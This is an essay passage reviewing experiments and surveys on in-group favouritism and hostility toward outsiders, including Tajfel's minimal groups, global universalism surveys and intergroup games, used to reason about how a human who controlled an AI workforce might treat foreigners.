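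A group can be a good neighbour if it punishes its own members for wronging outsiders. Butler and colleagues describe a model by the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin in which each ethnic group punishes its own members for wronging the other group, and trusts the other group to do the same. This keeps the peace because each side wants to avoid a feud. A controller with no reason to fear a feud could stop punishing insiders who preyed on outsiders, and the outsiders could do little about it.

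Experiments in which researchers create the groups themselves have given mixed results. Goette and colleagues (2012) assigned people to arbitrary groups and found that the victim's group made no difference to punishment. They suggested that people feel special empathy for fellow members only where real social ties exist. Butler and colleagues divided 100 students in Rome into arbitrary groups and measured how much bystanders would pay for the chance to impose a small, fixed punishment. Bystanders paid more to punish an outsider who had been unfair to an insider than to punish an insider who had done the same. In separate sessions with 96 students who were not divided into groups, bystanders seemed to treat everyone as an insider. This is encouraging because it suggests that people start out inclusive and become partial once they are divided, but a controller would live in a world already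 divided into many groups.

Where people draw those lines can change. *Nationalism and Social Sanctioning Across Ethnic Lines* (2017) describes a similar game played by two ethnic groups along the Kenya–Tanzania border. On the Kenyan side, bystanders punished more when someone from the other ethnic group had cheated one of their own. On the Tanzanian side, ethnicity made no difference to sharing or punishment. The researchers link this contrast to documented differences in the strength of nationalism between the two countries. If they are right, national feeling led Tanzanians to protect members of the other ethnic group as they did their own, but it would not follow that they protected foreigners too.

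### What children think groups owe one another

Rhodes and Chalik (2013) used a version of Turiel's test in which the victim's group varied. They told 124 children in New York, aged 3 to 9, about two invented groups, the red-shirted Flurps and the blue-shirted Zazzes. In one version, the members of each group built a tower of blocks together. In another, one group spoke English and the other French. A child in the story then teased someone from their own group or the other one, left them out or refused to share crackers with them.

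The children rated the act from 0 ("OK") to 3 ("very, very bad"). The experimenter then asked them to pretend that the teachers allowed such behaviour and to rate it again. In the second of the three studies, with 63 preschoolers, the average rating for harming a member of one's own group fell from 2.20 to 1.97, a change small enough to be chance. The rating for harming a member of the other group fell from 2.23 to 1.77, a statistically reliable change. The other two studies, one with children aged 7 to 9, showed the same pattern. In Turiel's terms, the children treated hurting a fellow member as a moral wrong and hurting an outsider as something closer to a breach of convention.

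The ratings support a weaker claim than Rhodes and Chalik's conclusion that children see people as "intrinsically obligated only to their own group members". With the rule in force, the preschoolers thought that hurting an outsider was just as bad as hurting an insider, and without the rule they still rated hurting an outsider close to "pretty bad". The children were expressing an idea of how groups work, not favouring their own side, since they belonged to neither group. In that idea, outsiders depend more than insiders on a rule against mistreating them. If adults share it, it is a bad idea for a controller to hold, because a controller can decide what is forbidden.

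The researchers raise doubts about how far the result extends. The groups were new to the children, the experimenters gave them names that may have made the division seem important, and the suspended rule was openly make-believe. The harms were also mild, which may matter. The editorial *Group norms and moral development* describes a study in which Yuly-Youngblood and colleagues found that children ignored group membership when they judged physical attacks, especially deliberate ones, but were biased when they judged other kinds of aggression. So the rule against violence may protect more people than the rules against excluding or depriving someone. Outsiders would then have some protection from attack, but less from a controller who refused to share medicine or energy with them.

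*The Development of Intergroup Cooperation* suggests that care and fairness may also differ in how far they extend to outsiders. Children in the study made similar fairness decisions for their own group and the other group. When the task concerned care, they were more likely to give something unpleasant to a child from the other group, especially if they were boys.

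## How people share money and cooperate across group lines

A controller would constantly decide who gets what, but would seldom judge a thief in a distant country. Economists have studied how people make decisions about money by asking them to divide it, or to trust a partner with it, and varying the other person's group.

### Dividing a hundred dollars

Benjamin Enke, who ran the folklore study, and two colleagues asked 6,591 Americans to imagine dividing $100 between two people (Enke, Rodríguez-Padilla and Zimmermann 2021, *Moral Universalism*). The first was from one of the participant's own groups, such as a neighbour, a colleague or a person of the same religion, and the second was a randomly chosen stranger. Participants had to assume that both people had the same income and that neither would find out who had sent the money.

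Participants had to give away the whole $100, so the test measures only where they direct the money, not how generous they are. A billionaire who has never given to charity could get the same score as a nurse who gives away half her pay.

The score is the average number of dollars a person gives to the more distant recipient across three equally weighted sets of questions, 16 in all. Suppose a woman in Ohio takes the survey. In the first ten questions, she divides money between someone from one of her own groups and a random American, and gives the random American $40 on average. In the next question, she divides money between a random American and a random person from anywhere in the world, and gives the second person $25. In the last five, she divides money between a person anywhere in the world who shares, say, her language or religion and a random person from anywhere, who gets $40 on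 average. Her score is the average of 40, 25 and 40, which is 35. Someone who always split equally would score 50, and someone who always gave everything to the closer person would score 0. A split can also be converted into a weight on outsiders, given an assumption about how quickly extra money loses value to the person who receives it.

On average the Americans gave about $62 to the member of their own group and $38 to the stranger. Individuals were fairly consistent across groups, so a person who favoured relatives heavily tended to favour people of the same race as well. Across these questions and a matching set about trust, differences between people explained 31% of the variation in answers, compared with 8% for differences between the groups. People who treated strangers and members of their own groups more equally reported giving less to local charities and more to national and global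 ones. They also had fewer friends and felt lonelier.

The money was imaginary, so Enke and colleagues gave a smaller sample the same kind of question twice, a week apart, once with real payments. The two sets of answers correlated at 0.50. When another sample made the real-money choices twice, the correlation was 0.45, so imaginary choices predicted real ones about as well as a second round of real choices did.

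### Sixty countries

In *Universalism*, Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) gave a shorter version of the test to 63,788 people in 60 countries that together hold 85% of the world's population. Gallup interviewed them in late 2020 and early 2021, nearly always by telephone. Respondents were asked to split the local equivalent of $1,000 between two recipients, assuming that both had the same standard of living. Each respondent answered two questions in which one recipient was a relative, friend, neighbour, fellow believer or person of the same ethnic background, and the other was a random stranger from the same country. In the last question, one recipient was a random compatriot and the other was a random person from anywhere in the world.

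When respondents divided money between a closer and a more distant person, the more distant person received about 37%. Respondents favoured relatives most, and people who shared their religion or ethnic background least. In the average country, they gave a compatriot about $625 and a foreigner about $375, even though compatriots are mostly strangers too.

The averages hide large differences between people. The table sorts respondents by how they divided the money over all their answers.

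| Overall division | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Everything to the closer person | 6% |
| More to the closer person, but not everything | 60% |
| Equal | 27% |
| Slightly more to the more distant person | 7% |

Half of the individual decisions were equal splits, and only 15% gave the closer person everything. These figures are evidence against the view that people care only for their own, and they give a defender of premise 2 solid support. They suggest that more than a quarter of humanity gives a stranger the same as a friend when nothing else distinguishes them.

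The same table is less reassuring when one person holds all the power, because the outcome then depends on that one person's preferences. About one respondent in six gave the more distant person a fifth of the money or less. If people reach a point where they want nothing more for those close to them, some of these respondents might have been more generous with a larger sum, but the survey didn't test that.

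The average share given to the more distant person ranged from about 26% in China, India and Israel to 46% in Ethiopia. People in richer countries were, if anything, slightly less even-handed, although psychologists have often supposed that the rich West is unusually universalist. Country of residence explained only 8.4% of the variation. Some of the rest is noise in the answers, but a controller's nationality would still be a poor guide to how they would treat strangers. Age and sex would also be poor guides, since men gave the stranger about two percentage points less than women did, and an 80-year-old gave about five points less than a 20-year-old.

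How people treat strangers at home also does not reliably predict how they treat foreigners. The correlation between the two scores was 0.32. Western Europeans were particularly even-handed between compatriots and foreigners, while people in East Asia, North Africa and the Middle East did better on the questions about their own country. A controller who has always treated fellow citizens fairly might still give foreigners much lower priority.

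### Trust, kinship and democracy

Cappelen and colleagues also found that in countries that scored higher on even-handedness, people's trust in foreigners, people of other religions and people they had just met was closer to their trust in family, neighbours and acquaintances. Among countries of similar income, the correlation between a higher score and a narrower gap in trust was 0.64.

Economic history also seems to matter. People favour their own group more where extended families have traditionally been close-knit and cousins often marry. They also do so where their ancestors farmed with large irrigation systems, which neighbours had to build and maintain together. The usual explanation is that people learn to be loyal to those their livelihood depends on, which fits what Enke found about trade in folklore. These are correlations between countries, and Cappelen and colleagues do not claim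 that any one of these factors causes even-handedness.

The evidence on democracy is somewhat better, because it comes from comparing people within a country. In some countries the young have spent more of their lives under democracy than the old, and in others less. Holding age and country constant, people with longer experience of democracy gave strangers more. Migrants born in more democratic countries also gave strangers more than other migrants living in the same place did.

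Growing up in a democracy is linked mainly with how people treat fellow citizens, so it seems to be weak evidence that a controller would treat foreigners well. Among the 2,741 migrants, a democratic upbringing showed no reliable connection with generosity to foreigners. In the comparison of age groups, that connection weakened once the researchers allowed for income, education and similar traits, and what remained could have been chance. They mention the philosopher John Rawls's argument that fair institutions create obligations to compatriots and not to foreigners. Democracy may teach people to see the whole nation as "us", as nationalism seems to have done on the Tanzanian side of the Kenyan border.

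### Do people think they ought to split equally?

To test whether people favour their friends while feeling that they should not, Cappelen and colleagues asked half of the respondents to divide the money as they thought morally right. The share going to the closer person fell by only 0.6 percentage points, from 63.4%. Some of these respondents also had to assume that both recipients were equally good people, which made no reliable difference. A belief that one's own people are more deserving therefore probably explains little of the favouritism.

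In its abstract, the 2022 working paper *Moral Universalism: Global Evidence* concluded from this that the variation in even-handedness "almost entirely reflects" differences in people's moral views about how to treat different relationships. The published abstract omits that sentence, and the article says that departures from equal treatment are "primarily but not exclusively" due to moral considerations. The weaker claim is better supported, because a change of 0.6 points could mean either that most people think it right to favour their own or that respondents paid little attention to a few extra words over the telephone. Even the weaker claim suggests that many people who give a stranger less believe they are doing nothing wrong, which fits a hint in Curry's codebook.

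### How far to trust the splits

Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2026), in *How to properly measure moral universalism*, object to the wording of the original American test. They accept that it should measure the pull of group membership alone, and argue that "assume the same income" fails to remove other considerations:

- The same income buys much more in Ethiopia than in the United States, so an American who wanted both recipients to benefit equally might send more to the American.
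- Few people in very poor countries earn an American income. A participant who tries to picture one who does may end up thinking of someone in France or Canada.
- Two people with the same income can have very different savings, property and debts.
- An income of $20,000 puts someone near the bottom in the United States and near the top in Uganda, and people may judge need by local standards.
- Groups overlap. About 70% of Americans are Christian, so when a Christian divides money between a fellow Christian and a random American, the "stranger" is usually a Christian too.

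The first of these problems would make people look more partial than they are, while the second and fifth would make them look less partial, because the supposed outsider is closer to them than intended. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne present no new data and leave open whether better wording would change the results.

The objections weaken the 60-country survey less, because it already referred to the same standard of living, which is close to the wording the critics recommend, and scaled the sum to local incomes. Overlap between groups still makes the answers about religion and ethnicity harder to interpret, and may account for some of the equal splits there. But the critics point out that this problem mostly doesn't affect the comparison between a compatriot and someone from anywhere in the world, except in countries as populous as China and India, where a random person is quite likely to be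 a compatriot. That comparison matters most here, since outsiders under a controller would mostly be foreigners.

Cappelen and colleagues found that in 11% of decisions, respondents gave more to the stranger than to the closer person. Among these respondents, those who gave the stranger more in the survey were less likely to have helped a stranger in the past month. The researchers concluded that many of them, or their interviewers, had confused the two recipients, and reversed the answers of 4,328 people. Most findings hold without this correction, but the comparison of age groups within countries, which is the best evidence that democracy matters, does not.

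The score is also only weakly related to helping strangers. People who score 50 are only six percentage points more likely to have recently helped a stranger than people who score 0. Respondents may also have wanted to sound fair to the interviewer, which would inflate the number of equal splits. Cappelen and colleagues can't rule this out, though they think it is less of a concern by telephone than face to face.

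### Giving as a person and giving as a state

All these questions are about private gifts. A controller who allocated vaccines or electricity would be acting more like a government, and people may apply different standards to governments. *The Heart Has Reasons That Reason Cannot Understand* (Athias and Ventelou, 2026) tested this in a 2021 survey in France. Respondents first divided €40 of their own as a gift between a French national and an outsider, both living in France. They then said how the French state should divide €40 from its general budget, and finally €40 that it had to spend on healthcare.

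French respondents gave the outsider about 10% less when the money came from the state's budget than when it was their own. For healthcare, the reduction was about 4%. Everyone answered the questions in the same order, so repetition may explain some of the change. But if people had simply become less generous with each question, the drop should have been larger for healthcare, which came last. Respondents who did better on a short reasoning test reduced the outsider's share more, which Athias and Ventelou interpret as a sign that people weigh considerations specific to public spending.

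The shift is small, and the smaller drop for healthcare is good news for people who would depend on a controller for medicine, but it is still a shift in the wrong direction. Cappelen and colleagues found something similar when they asked people whether the national government should focus on helping the poor at home rather than elsewhere. Even respondents who split their own imaginary money equally gave answers that averaged between "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree". Many of them presumably think that a government owes something special to the citizens who fund it. A controller with an AI workforce wouldn't need anyone's taxes, but might still reason this way if they still felt like the head of a nation.

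### Cooperating with foreigners

*National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest international experiment on cooperation, in which 18,411 people played a *prisoner's dilemma*. In this game, two players do best together if both cooperate, but each does better individually by not cooperating. Cooperating therefore leaves a player with less money, whereas dividing imaginary money between two other people does not.

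Two players each start with ten units of money and decide how much to hand to the other, without knowing what the other will do. The receiver gets double the amount handed over. Each player ends with ten if both keep everything, and with twenty if both hand over everything. If one hands over everything and the other nothing, the first ends with nothing and the second with thirty. A player earns more by keeping the money whatever the partner does, so people hand it over out of goodwill, or because they expect goodwill and want to repay it.

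Each player made twelve such decisions, each with a different partner and without learning the result. Four partners came from the player's own country, four from other countries, and four were people whose nationality the player did not know. For half the decisions, the researchers told players that their choice would be published online under a nickname.

On average, players handed over 41.5% of their money. They gave more to compatriots than to other partners in all 42 nations, and the difference was statistically reliable in 39. The average difference was small, at 0.22 standard deviations. If gifts followed a bell curve, a random gift to a compatriot would be larger than a random gift to another partner about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no favouritism.

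In a second paper on the same experiment, *Political Ideology, Cooperation, and National Parochialism Across 42 Nations*, Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2020) report that players gave slightly more to partners they knew to be foreign than to partners of unknown nationality. They conclude that players were favouring compatriots, not penalising foreigners, though the game gave players no way to pay to hurt a partner. The foreign partners came from only sixteen nations, including Canada, Kenya, Sweden and Singapore. No South Korean was paired with a Japanese partner and no Pole with a Russian, so the result is better evidence about how people treat foreigners in general than about how they treat rivals.

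People favoured compatriots over others by about the same amount whether or not their choice would be public, though they were slightly less generous to every kind of partner in private. The experiment suggests that favouritism doesn't depend on an audience, so a controller secure enough not to need their compatriots' approval might still favour them.

Romano and colleagues expected favouritism to vary with the rule of law, religion, family structure or the history of disease, but none of these made a reliable difference. Variation between people within a nation was roughly ten times as large as variation between nations. People on the left favoured compatriots slightly less, but the link was reliable in only six nations. The 60-country survey found much larger national differences, perhaps because its questions forced people to take from one recipient to give to the other.

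Another part of the gap comes from trust. Players expected compatriots to hand over more, and those expectations correlated with their own favouritism. A controller would not have to worry about whether a Bolivian farmer would return a favour, so this part of the gap might disappear.

A pooled analysis of earlier experiments supports that more hopeful reading. Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014) found that people cooperated more with members of their own group by 0.32 standard deviations. The gap was 0.42 in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each player's result depends on what the other does. It was 0.19 in games where one player divides money and the other has no say, which are much closer to a controller's position. Cappelen and colleagues cite this analysis as finding that the gap was as large with imaginary money as with real payments, which makes the surveys easier to believe.

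A more recent experiment in 20 countries found a much larger effect. *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* (2025) reports that the odds of a generous choice were more than four times as high when the other person belonged to the participant's own group. If people helped an outsider half of the time, for example, they would help an insider about 82% of the time. Favouritism appeared in every country, although its strength varied considerably.

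In most of the countries in that study, generous participants discriminated more than selfish ones, though in a few the reverse was true. This is to be expected, since someone who gives nothing to anybody treats everyone alike. But it matters for people who would trust any controller who is kind to family and friends. Such kindness makes a controller more likely to give something to somebody, but in this study the gifts of generous people usually depended more on who was receiving them.

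### Experiments without a gap, and lost wallets

People do not always favor their own group. *In Wrong Anticipation* describes an experiment with German, Israeli and Palestinian participants, in which an investor sent money to a partner who could send some back. Investors in each country did not send reliably less to foreigners than to compatriots. In one of the two studies, Germans sent more to Palestinians than to other Germans. The lack of reliable bias against foreigners is striking given the conflict between Israelis and Palestinians, but the evidence comes from a small number of places and from people who had agreed to take part in research.

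*Conflicting identities and cooperation between groups* (2025) reports a prisoner's dilemma played by participants from different centres of a mentoring programme. 16% cooperated more with their own centre, 16% cooperated more with the other centre, and 68% treated both alike. The division between mentoring centres is much weaker than the division between nations, so this is better evidence that people can ignore a group boundary than that they will ignore an important one.

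Researchers have also tested people who didn't know they were being studied. In 40 countries, a team handed in wallets at reception desks, saying they had found them in the street. Each contained a key, a shopping list and business cards with an email address, and some also contained the equivalent of $13.45 in local currency. The Economist reports that staff contacted the owner about 51% of the wallets with money and 40% of those without, and that wallets with money were reported more often in 38 of the countries. Most economists would probably have guessed the opposite. This is encouraging evidence that honesty extends to strangers even when cheating would be easy. But the name on the cards was always that of a local man, so the experiment didn't test honesty toward foreigners.

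*A letter for Dr. Outgroup* (Hellmann, Berthold and colleagues, 2015) reports experiments in Germany that varied the recipient's name on "lost" letters. The researchers left the letters, which looked stamped, in public places and counted how many passers-by sent on. Some recipients had Turkish names, and some had a doctorate, which the researchers thought might protect a Turkish resident from discrimination. They interpret the rate of return as a measure of voluntary help, though posting a letter is a very small favour. In the first experiment, the discrimination was against Turkish recipients without a doctorate.

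## Favouring one's own group and harming another

A passer-by who leaves a letter lying on the pavement because the name on it is Turkish may dislike Turks, or may simply take less trouble for them than for people with German names. Both motives have the same result here, but in a controller, hostility would be more likely to lead to harm, and favouritism to neglect. Most experiments on sharing money cannot separate the two motives, because they measure how much less outsiders get, not whether the giver wants them to have less.

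### Attachment without hostility

The sociologist William Graham Sumner wrote in 1906 that loyalty within a group and hatred of outsiders grow together, because war with outsiders makes people keep the peace among themselves. Brewer (1999), in *The Psychology of Prejudice*, follows the psychologist Gordon Allport in arguing instead that people become attached to their own group first, and that this attachment can go with any attitude to other groups, from mild liking to hatred.

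Her best evidence comes from interviews with 30 ethnic groups in East Africa, which she and Donald Campbell published in 1976. Almost every group rated itself above all the others for honesty, friendliness and trustworthiness. But there was essentially no correlation between how highly a group thought of itself and how inclined it was to keep its distance from outsiders. One person told the interviewers, "we have our ways and they have their ways". With only 30 groups, the study could have missed a moderate link, and people's answers to an interviewer may not match what they do in a drought. Still, if Sumner had been right, the link should have been strong.

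Brewer thinks favouritism can cause harm. Studies in the United States and Europe suggest that subtler forms of prejudice consist mainly of a lack of warmth towards outsiders. People are less likely to help outsiders when the situation is ambiguous, give them less benefit of the doubt, and think them less deserving of public welfare. A controller with this outlook could feel no hatred for a foreign population and still leave it without medicine.

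### What a payoff table can reveal

Henri Tajfel wanted to know how little it takes to make people favour a group, so he, Billig and colleagues put teenagers into meaningless groups (*Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, 1971). *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, describes the procedure. The teenagers guessed how many dots were on a screen, or chose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. The experimenters then privately told each teenager which group they were in, supposedly based on their answers but really at random. Nobody knew who else was in their group. Each teenager then divided money between anonymous members of the two groups by choosing from a table of payoffs.

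Sidanius, Haley and colleagues (2007), in *Vladimir's Choice and the Distribution of Social Resources*, adapted one of these tables for white students at the University of California, Los Angeles. They told the students that the university's governing board was going to fund student organisations, some of them mostly white and some mostly minority, and asked how it should divide the money. The seven options, in millions of dollars, and the choices of the 176 students who answered were:

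| White organisations | Minority organisations | Total | White lead | Students choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 25 | 44 | −6 | 11.4% |
| 17 | 21 | 38 | −4 | 6.8% |
| 15 | 17 | 32 | −2 | 10.2% |
| 13 | 13 | 26 | 0 | 55.7% |
| 11 | 9 | 20 | 2 | 6.8% |
| 9 | 5 | 14 | 4 | 4.5% |
| 7 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 4.5% |

A student who wants the two groups together to have as much as possible should choose the first row. So should a student who cares only about the white organisations, since that row gives them the most, $19 million. Each lower row gives both groups less money and improves only the white organisations' position relative to the other group. In the last row they get $12 million less than in the first, but they are $6 million ahead instead of $6 million behind. The paper's title comes from a fable in which God offers the peasant Vladimir anything he likes, on condition that his neighbour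 gets twice as much. Vladimir asks God to take out one of his eyes, so that his neighbour will lose both.

This table can't separate a wish for joint gain from a wish for in-group gain, because the same row satisfies both. A different set of options could, such as letting a student give their own group 10 and the other 30, or 16 and 14, or 12 and 1. The first option produces the largest total, the second gives their own group the most, and the third puts their own group furthest ahead. A controller who would choose the first would benefit outsiders, one who would choose the second ignores them, and one who would choose the third would give up some of their own group's gain to keep outsiders further behind.

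Over half of the students divided the money equally. Another 28% let the white organisations fall behind so that everyone would have more, and the remaining 16% accepted less money for the white organisations to put them ahead of the minority ones. This last group tended to see whites and minorities as competitors, or to believe that some groups should dominate others. How strongly they identified with other white people made no reliable difference, which fits Brewer's view. The students were also only giving an opinion about someone else's money.

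Tajfel and colleagues reported that the clearest influence on teenagers' choices was the wish for the largest possible difference between the groups, even when this meant giving up other advantages. Later researchers objected that his payoff tables did not measure each motive independently. Gary Bornstein and colleagues designed new tables in 1983 and did not consistently find people favouring their own group, although others have reproduced Tajfel's results with improved tables. The safest conclusion is that people very often favour their own group even when it is arbitrary, and that some of them, probably a minority, will make it poorer to keep it ahead.

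That minority matters because abundance would not soften its attitude to outsiders. A controller who wanted a gap between insiders and outsiders would see anything the outsiders received as a loss, however rich the insiders already were.

### Handing out harm

*Positive–Negative Asymmetry in Social Discrimination* (1998), by Amélie Mummendey and Sabine Otten, describes experiments in which belonging to an arbitrary group was enough to make people favour that group when they gave out good things, such as money, but not when they gave out unpleasant things, such as fines.

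The results with unpleasant outcomes are hard to reconcile with Tajfel's explanation that people discriminate to feel that their group is better than another. Fining the other group more heavily would create a gap just as well as paying it less. Mummendey argued in *Positive distinctiveness and social discrimination* (1995) that these results throw severe doubt on how robust the effect of arbitrary groups is.

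The difference between benefits and harms is less clear than that suggests. Buhl's *Positive-Negative Asymmetry in Social Discrimination* (1999) pooled 52 results and confirmed that favouritism is stronger when people give out benefits, but some remained when they gave out harms. Tajfel's original experiments found favouritism with penalties as well as rewards. A 2017 meta-analysis summarised by Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues also found mixed results, with a few studies confirming the difference and others finding none. People are probably somewhat reluctant to hurt outsiders, but not enough for it to show up in every study.

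The reason people hold back from harming outsiders matters for predicting what a controller would do. *Discrimination and the Positive-Negative Asymmetry Effect* (Amiot and Bourhis, 2003) examines the explanation that people follow a norm under which giving their own group extra benefits is more acceptable than giving another group extra pain. A controller who had absorbed this norm might follow it even with nobody watching, but one who had only feared disapproval would have nothing left to fear. Alternatively, people may hold back because they think harder before hurting anyone, which would protect outsiders only if the controller noticed the harm. A plan to flood a foreign valley would probably reach the controller as an AI-written proposal for cheap electricity that mentioned the displaced villagers only in its details.

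### A game in which hurting is optional

In most real conflicts it is hard to tell whether a soldier is fighting for his own side or against the other. In 2008 Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv published a game that separates the two. It has two groups of three players:

1. Each player receives ten tokens. A token is worth two units of money to a player who keeps it.
2. A token put into the first pool pays one unit to each member of the player's own group, including the player.
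3. A token put into the second pool does the same, and also takes one unit from each member of the other group.

A player who gives a token to either pool loses one unit overall, and their two teammates gain one each. So a player who wants to help their group and places no weight on the other group has no reason to prefer either pool. Any ill will towards the other group should tip them towards the second pool, while any goodwill or reluctance to cause harm should tip them towards the first.

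Nearly all the tokens that players gave up went into the first pool. When group members could talk before playing, they gave more to help one another but no more to hurt the other group. People who were indifferent to outsiders would have split their tokens between the pools more or less at random, so most players must have cared a little about the other group, or at least thought it wrong to hurt them for no gain.

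In an older version of the game, only the harmful pool exists, and people do contribute to it. Halevy and colleagues later had groups play repeatedly, after putting half of them through a phase of heightened conflict. Conflict fell significantly when players could help their own side without hurting the other. Some apparent hostility is therefore loyalty that people have no harmless way to act on. This is one of the better reasons for optimism about a controller, who would have so many ways to enrich their own people that they would seldom need to harm anyone else to do it.

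In another of Halevy's experiments, groups that had fallen behind put substantially more into the harmful pool, whether the other group or bad luck had caused their disadvantage. They seem to have harmed the other group to avoid being worse off than it. A controller's group would be far ahead of everyone else, so this motive should weaken, unless its members still saw themselves as a historically wronged people.

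### Refusing to help

Arbitrary groups have no history, so Ori Weisel and Robert Böhm recruited football fans and supporters of political parties for *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups* (2015). They found that even these participants were mostly reluctant to harm the other group, unless they saw the difference between the groups as a moral one.

They also designed a version in which the second pool helps the other group instead of hurting it. For the same price, a player can benefit either their own group alone or both groups. Enmity had not made players more likely to harm the other group in the first version, but here players who felt more of it were more likely to withhold help that would have cost them nothing extra.

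Hostility can therefore produce neglect, and neglect caused by hostility is harder to correct. If the townspeople let their surplus water evaporate because they had never thought about the village, someone could point out that they could send it down the valley without losing anything. That argument would not persuade them if they didn't want the village to have water.

In *Individuals prefer to harm their own group rather than help an opposing group*, Gershon and Fridman (2022) asked 797 Americans and 393 Britons to alter real donations to organisations on both sides of a political divide, such as abortion, gun control or party politics, and carried out the choices of ten participants picked at random. Some participants chose between adding a dollar to their own side's donation and taking a dollar from their opponents', and 72.5% added to their own, much as Brewer would expect. The others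 had to give the opposing side a dollar more or their own side a dollar less, and about 74% took the dollar from their own side.

Gershon and Fridman found that people would rather take money from their own group than give it to an opposing one, even though they generally believed that their own side made better use of the money. In a further experiment, people preferred this even when their own group lost more than three times what the other would have gained. Gershon and Fridman think that helping an opponent feels like a greater betrayal of one's identity than hurting one's own side. More participants helped the other group when they were led to believe that their own side approved.

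Refusing to give a dollar to an opposing campaign group doesn't necessarily show ill will towards its supporters. Someone who thinks abortion is murder has good reason not to fund it, and might still pay for a pro-choice neighbour's medicine. But Gershon and Fridman also describe a case that involved people rather than causes. After a federal court ruled against the whites-only swimming pool in Montgomery, Alabama, in 1959, the white town council closed the pool to everyone rather than let Black families in.

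### How favouritism turns hostile

Brewer lists several ways attachment to one's own group can become hatred of another, and a controller's position would affect each differently.

Threat is the best-documented link between favouring one's own group and harming another. A study of Black South Africans by John Duckitt and Thobi Mphuthing found that those who identified strongly with their own group had more negative attitudes to Afrikaners, with whom they saw themselves in conflict, but not to English-speaking whites. A controller whom nobody could overthrow would have less to fear, though Brewer notes that an imagined threat has the same effect as a real one. Political leaders also stir up hatred to win followers, which a controller with an AI workforce would have little reason to do.

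Contempt is more worrying because it doesn't depend on fear. Members of a large group may see their customs as the only moral ones and look down on people who live differently. Brewer observes that groups that despise one another have often lived in peace for long periods by keeping apart, but that the prospect of close contact or integration alone can set off expulsions and ethnic cleansing. A controller's projects would reach everywhere, so few populations could count on being left alone.

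Shared values can make relations between groups worse. Two groups that value different things can each feel superior by its own standard, but if they value the same things, only one can be superior. All societies admire courage, generosity and loyalty, which reassures people who would trust any human controller. On Brewer's account, that agreement could also give a proud people more reason to resent a neighbour who seemed to have more of these qualities.

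She thinks belonging to many groups at once offers outsiders some protection. She and a colleague asked over 200 American students for the five memberships that mattered most to them, and got lists such as Catholic, man, engineering student, Ohio State student and Republican. Religion, ethnicity, sex and politics were essentially uncorrelated, so someone outside one of a student's groups would often belong to another. A controller with such a mixture of loyalties would have fellow members in many countries, but might not feel loyal to all of them. A white American Catholic may feel kinship with all Catholics and all Americans, or only with other white American Catholics.

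### Did kindness evolve together with war?

The experiments suggest that hostility is rarer than favouritism and depends more on circumstances. They do not explain why either exists, which makes it hard to guess what would happen to them in someone who no longer needed allies. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, offer an evolutionary account that closely connects the two. They use "parochialism" to mean hostility towards other groups, which is stronger than favouring one's own.

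Their puzzle is that kindness to one's group and hostility to outsiders are both expensive. Altruists pay for benefits that others enjoy, and hostile people miss out on trade and risk their lives. Natural selection should remove both. In their computer simulation, 20 groups of 26 people live side by side. Each person inherits two traits, being either altruistic or selfish and either hostile or tolerant. Only people who are both hostile and altruistic will fight, because selfish people won't risk death for their group. Each generation goes through these steps:

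1. Every group meets another. The meeting is more likely to be hostile if either group has many hostile members. If nine people in ten are tolerant on both sides, the chance is 19%; if only half are, it is 75%.
2. In a peaceful meeting, the tolerant people on each side gain from dealing with one another. A hostile meeting may lead to war, and war is more likely if one group has a much larger share of fighters.
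3. In a war, 14% of the fighters on both sides die. If the stronger group wins, it also kills many of the losers and fills their places with its own children.
4. Altruists pay for goods that their whole group shares. People then have children in proportion to how well they have done, and a quarter of the new generation move to other groups.

Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of the other are fighters. A hostile meeting between them leads to war one time in five, and a defeat kills half of the weaker group's remaining members.

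In the simulation, neither altruism towards one's own group nor hostility towards other groups survived on its own. Together they could spread, because groups with many fighters wiped out and replaced groups with few. The population spent most of its time in one of two conditions. In the peaceful one, about 15% of people were altruistic and about 15% hostile. In the warlike one, both figures were about 85%, and three quarters of meetings between groups were hostile. Wars in the warlike condition killed 3.6% of the population in each generation, less than a third of what archaeological and ethnographic evidence suggests for early humans. The population could switch between the two conditions in under 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

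Choi and Bowles say there is no evidence that genes for these traits exist. They claim only that such genes could have spread together with war. Their model leaves out learning, and they point to ample evidence that teaching and upbringing can redirect or override people's hostility to outsiders. The result also depends on the conditions of early human life, since larger groups and more migration make fighters rarer.

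Others dispute those conditions. In 2013 the anthropologists Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg studied killings in 21 mobile forager societies and classified most as homicides, often over personal quarrels, and a minority as war. Brewer had already argued that groups can form without enemies, because people must share food, information and help to survive. If she is right, loyalty could have evolved in peaceful conditions, and there is less reason to expect a loyal person to be hostile to outsiders.

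If Choi and Bowles are right, a controller's hostility to outsiders would not end when it stopped being useful. Even in the ancestral world of their simulation, any fighter would have had more children by being tolerant or selfish. A controller who inherited this readiness to fight outsiders would keep it even with no need for fighters. In the simulation, evenly matched groups avoid fighting, as other primate groups do, and fights break out where one side is clearly stronger. A controller would have a greater advantage over everyone else than any forager band ever had over its rivals.

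### Expecting something in return

The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi explained favouritism differently. He thought people help members of their own group because they expect the group to look after those who do their share, and because they fear for their reputation if they don't help. They can expect such returns only within the group.

Toshio Yamagishi and Nobuhiro Mifune tested favouritism towards one's own group in 2008 by assigning people to arbitrary groups and having them play a *dictator game*, in which one player divides a sum of money with another who has no say. In one condition, both players knew which group the other belonged to. In the other, the giver knew the recipient's group but also knew that the recipient did not know theirs. Givers favoured their own group only in the first condition. They presumably liked their group just as much in the second, but a recipient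 who didn't know that the giver was a fellow member could not expect special treatment.

Tajfel's successors have disputed this. In *Discrimination in the Minimal Group Paradigm*, Gagnon and Bourhis (1996) tested the two explanations against each other with 94 students. Sidanius and colleagues cite the experiment as one of several that rule out self-interest as a simple explanation of why people favour their own group when the groups are arbitrary.

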